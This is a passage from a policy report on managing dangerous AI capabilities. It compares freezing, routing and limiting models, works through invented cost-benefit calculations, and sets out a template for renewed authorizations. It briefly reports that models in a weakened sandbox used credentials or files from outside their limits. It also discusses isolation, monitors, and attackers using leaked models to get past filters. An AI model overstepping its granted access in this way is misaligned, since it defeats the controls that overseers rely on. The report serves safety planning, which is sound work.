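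Switching to a less capable model may not help either. Help Net Security reports that in Anthropic's weakened sandbox, Sonnet 5.5 used credentials or files from outside in 5.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for the more capable Mythos 5.2. It makes more sense to limit every agent's authority and freeze any agent that can break through its limit.

### A model used only inside its developer

A model that stays inside the company can't advise the public, so the main dangers are that it misbehaves, is stolen or is misused by staff. The developer can identify its staff easily, but it may give internal agents wide access to its code and computers. Isolation, limited permissions and monitoring are therefore more useful than screening users' questions. If an agent gets past the isolation, the developer should freeze the affected work.

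A freeze does little harm to outsiders in this case, but the developer bears most of the loss and usually makes the decision, so it has a reason to wait too long. Signatories of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* promise that, even before release, they will continue developing or using a model only if its risks are acceptable. But they must give the EU's AI Office a full report on the model only when they put it on the market, so the office may learn little about a model that never leaves the company.

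### Weights that are already public

O'Brien, Ee and Williams say their restrictions are largely unenforceable once a model's weights are public. They suggest that cloud companies could partly make up for this, since most large-scale use of AI runs on their computers. A cloud company could check the identity of customers who rent a lot of computing power and shut down a harmful deployment when law enforcement asks. These measures wouldn't stop someone who runs the model on their own machines.

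The remaining options mostly protect other people from the model. Software makers can use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Developers of closed models can test their own safeguards against it, since attackers may use it to write jailbreaks.

Prevention is much more effective. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) advises developers of leading models to offer controlled access first, and to publish the weights only after enough time has passed without substantial harm and testing has given them enough confidence. This lets the developer discover unexpected skills while it can still withdraw the model.

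### Layers that fail together

Developers often combine responses so that one can catch what another misses. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) illustrates both the value and the weakness of this approach with a 1961 accident in which an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. One bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one mechanism and the aircraft's breakup defeated two more, leaving a single switch to prevent an explosion.

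If two safeguards each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. But if every attack that gets past the first also gets past the second, 10% get through and the second adds nothing. Fable 5's two cyber classifiers partly share this weakness, because the second checks only what the first has flagged. It can reduce false alarms but can't catch an attack the first missed.

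Skill at hacking is particularly likely to defeat several layers at once. In a third scenario from O'Brien, Ee and Williams, the weights of a powerful model leak, and attackers use it to get past another company's filters. That company considers keeping its own model available only to approved customers, but shuts down all access because the leaked model could help attackers break into the approved accounts.

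A developer should therefore choose layers that rely on different things, such as a classifier, an identity check and a network limit. For a model that is good at hacking, at least one layer should be hard to defeat with software, such as a computer with no physical connection to the internet.

### When does routing beat the alternatives?

An invented calculation shows how much depends on whether the limits work. Suppose that unrestricted use of a model for a year brings a benefit of B = 100 and an expected harm of H, in the same units. Routing keeps 95% of the benefit and prevents 90% of the harm. Freezing removes both. The net values are:

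- continuing: 100 − H
- routing: 95 − 0.1H
- freezing: 0

Routing beats continuing when 95 − 0.1H > 100 − H, that is, when H is above about 5.6. It beats freezing when 95 − 0.1H > 0, that is, when H is below 950. Routing is therefore the best of the three over a very wide range of H.

The range shrinks if the developer doesn't know how well routing works. Suppose routing is equally likely to prevent 90% or 20% of the harm. On average it prevents 55%, so its expected value is 95 − 0.45H. Routing then beats freezing only when H is below about 211, and beats continuing only when H is above about 9.

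| Expected harm (H) | Continuing | Routing that prevents 90% | Routing that prevents 90% or 20%, equally likely | Freezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | 94.5 | 92.75 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 85 | 50 | 0 |
| 500 | −400 | 45 | −130 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −900 | −5 | −355 | 0 |

False alarms affect the upper limit much less. If routing kept only 85% of the benefit but still prevented 90% of the harm, it would beat freezing up to H = 850. When the potential harm is large, a developer should therefore care most about the attacks its classifiers miss. When the harm is small, false alarms matter more because they can make routing worse than adding no limits.

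### Why catastrophic harm strains the calculation

The method works best for harms that are common enough to estimate. For an event that has never happened, nobody can reliably tell a probability of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 100,000, yet the choice between freezing and routing can depend on that difference. If a catastrophe counts as 10 million units of harm and its probability is 1 in 10,000, H is 1,000, and freezing is better than routing even when routing prevents 90% of the harm. If the probability is 1 in 100,000, H is 100, and routing is clearly better.

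The 90% figure can also mislead. If a filter blocks 90% of attacks, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, and one success may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

The calculation also leaves out the value of being able to reverse a decision, which matters because a developer can end a freeze next week if the evidence improves but nobody can undo a pandemic. It also assumes that good outcomes elsewhere can offset a very bad one, which makes little sense if few people survive to benefit.

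The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories to leave a safety margin for such uncertainty. The margin has to account for capability gains after the assessment, tests that understate a model's ability, and safeguards that people get around. The Code specifies only that the margin must be appropriate, so developers still have to choose its size.

One reasonable approach is to set a maximum acceptable chance of catastrophe before comparing costs and benefits, and to compare only the responses that stay below it. This still requires a rough estimate of that chance, but it prevents a large enough commercial benefit from justifying any level of danger. It doesn't always favour freezing, since taking a tool away from defenders can also lead to irreversible harm.

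### Freeze, limit, then loosen

A developer can change its response over time. It can freeze a model briefly while it builds and tests limits, then release the model behind broad limits and loosen them as evidence comes in.

The invented example shows when the opening freeze is worthwhile. With H = 200 and an unknown prevention rate, routing is worth only 5. Suppose a freeze lets testers find the true rate. If it is 90%, the developer uses routing, which is worth 75. If it is 20%, routing would be worth −65, so the developer keeps the model frozen. The average value is 37.5, or about 34 if the testing uses up a tenth of the year. But with H = 50, routing is the best choice at either rate, so the freeze would delay routing without changing the decision.

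Broad limits then let the developer release the model before it knows exactly which requests are dangerous, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that Anthropic released a public version less than three months after giving Mythos to a handful of organizations. The order can also change. Fable 5 already had broad limits when it was suspended in June, and it came back with tighter ones.

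Anthropic has loosened the limits since then. Fable 5.2, which followed the biology update, had about 40% fewer biology blocks and about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security. If the two biology reductions compound, Fable now blocks about 9% as many biology requests as it did at launch (0.15 × 0.60). This estimate is rough because Anthropic may have measured the two reductions on different users.

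Commercial pressure mostly favours looser safeguards, because customers notice a false alarm at once but often nobody notices a harmful answer that gets through. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

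Developers should therefore decide in advance what conditions must be met before they loosen restrictions. They might require a low miss rate on new attacks designed by outsiders and several months without a serious incident. They should also loosen restrictions in steps they can reverse, and release the weights last, if at all, because that step can't be undone.

### What should a renewed authorization record?

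Each time a developer or customer changes the limits, someone should write a new authorization. For the company with the coding assistant, a renewed authorization might look like this:

| Part | What it should record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New envelope | The model version, tools, users, uses and effects it allows | Fable 5.2 may edit and test code in the company's repositories for its own engineers, with no network access |
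| Evidence | The tests, who ran them, how much computation they used, and what nobody tested | A trial on 50 past tasks, plus Anthropic's published results; no test by the company of resistance to jailbreaks |
| Owner | A named person who can renew or withdraw approval | The head of security, with an engineer on duty who can switch the assistant off at night |
| Expiry | The date when approval ends unless the owner renews it | Three months from now, when the company returns to its previous assistant |
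| Triggers for review | Events that reopen the decision early | A new model or tool, a larger token budget, a published jailbreak, or a serious incident elsewhere |

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* similarly requires developers to explain why a model's risks are acceptable and to list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. They must also update their report if, for example, the model gets new tools or more computation, a similar model causes a near miss, or new findings suggest that the original assessment was seriously wrong. That last trigger could cover a new jailbreak in an unchanged model, which Zhang and Zhang's monitor would miss. A developer that deliberately changes a model must finish the new assessment before putting the changed version on the market.

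The Code requires regular updates for the most capable models, but a review date is weaker than an expiry date. If everyone forgets a review, the system may keep running, whereas an approval with an expiry date ends even if everyone forgets it. US government guidance on computer systems allows either. Rise8's *Ongoing Authorization* cites NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) as letting officials set a review frequency instead of an end date.

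For AI systems whose capabilities change within months, an expiry date on the approval is the safer default. But the company needs a working fallback for that date. Without one, the owner may renew the approval without reading it, to keep the engineers working.
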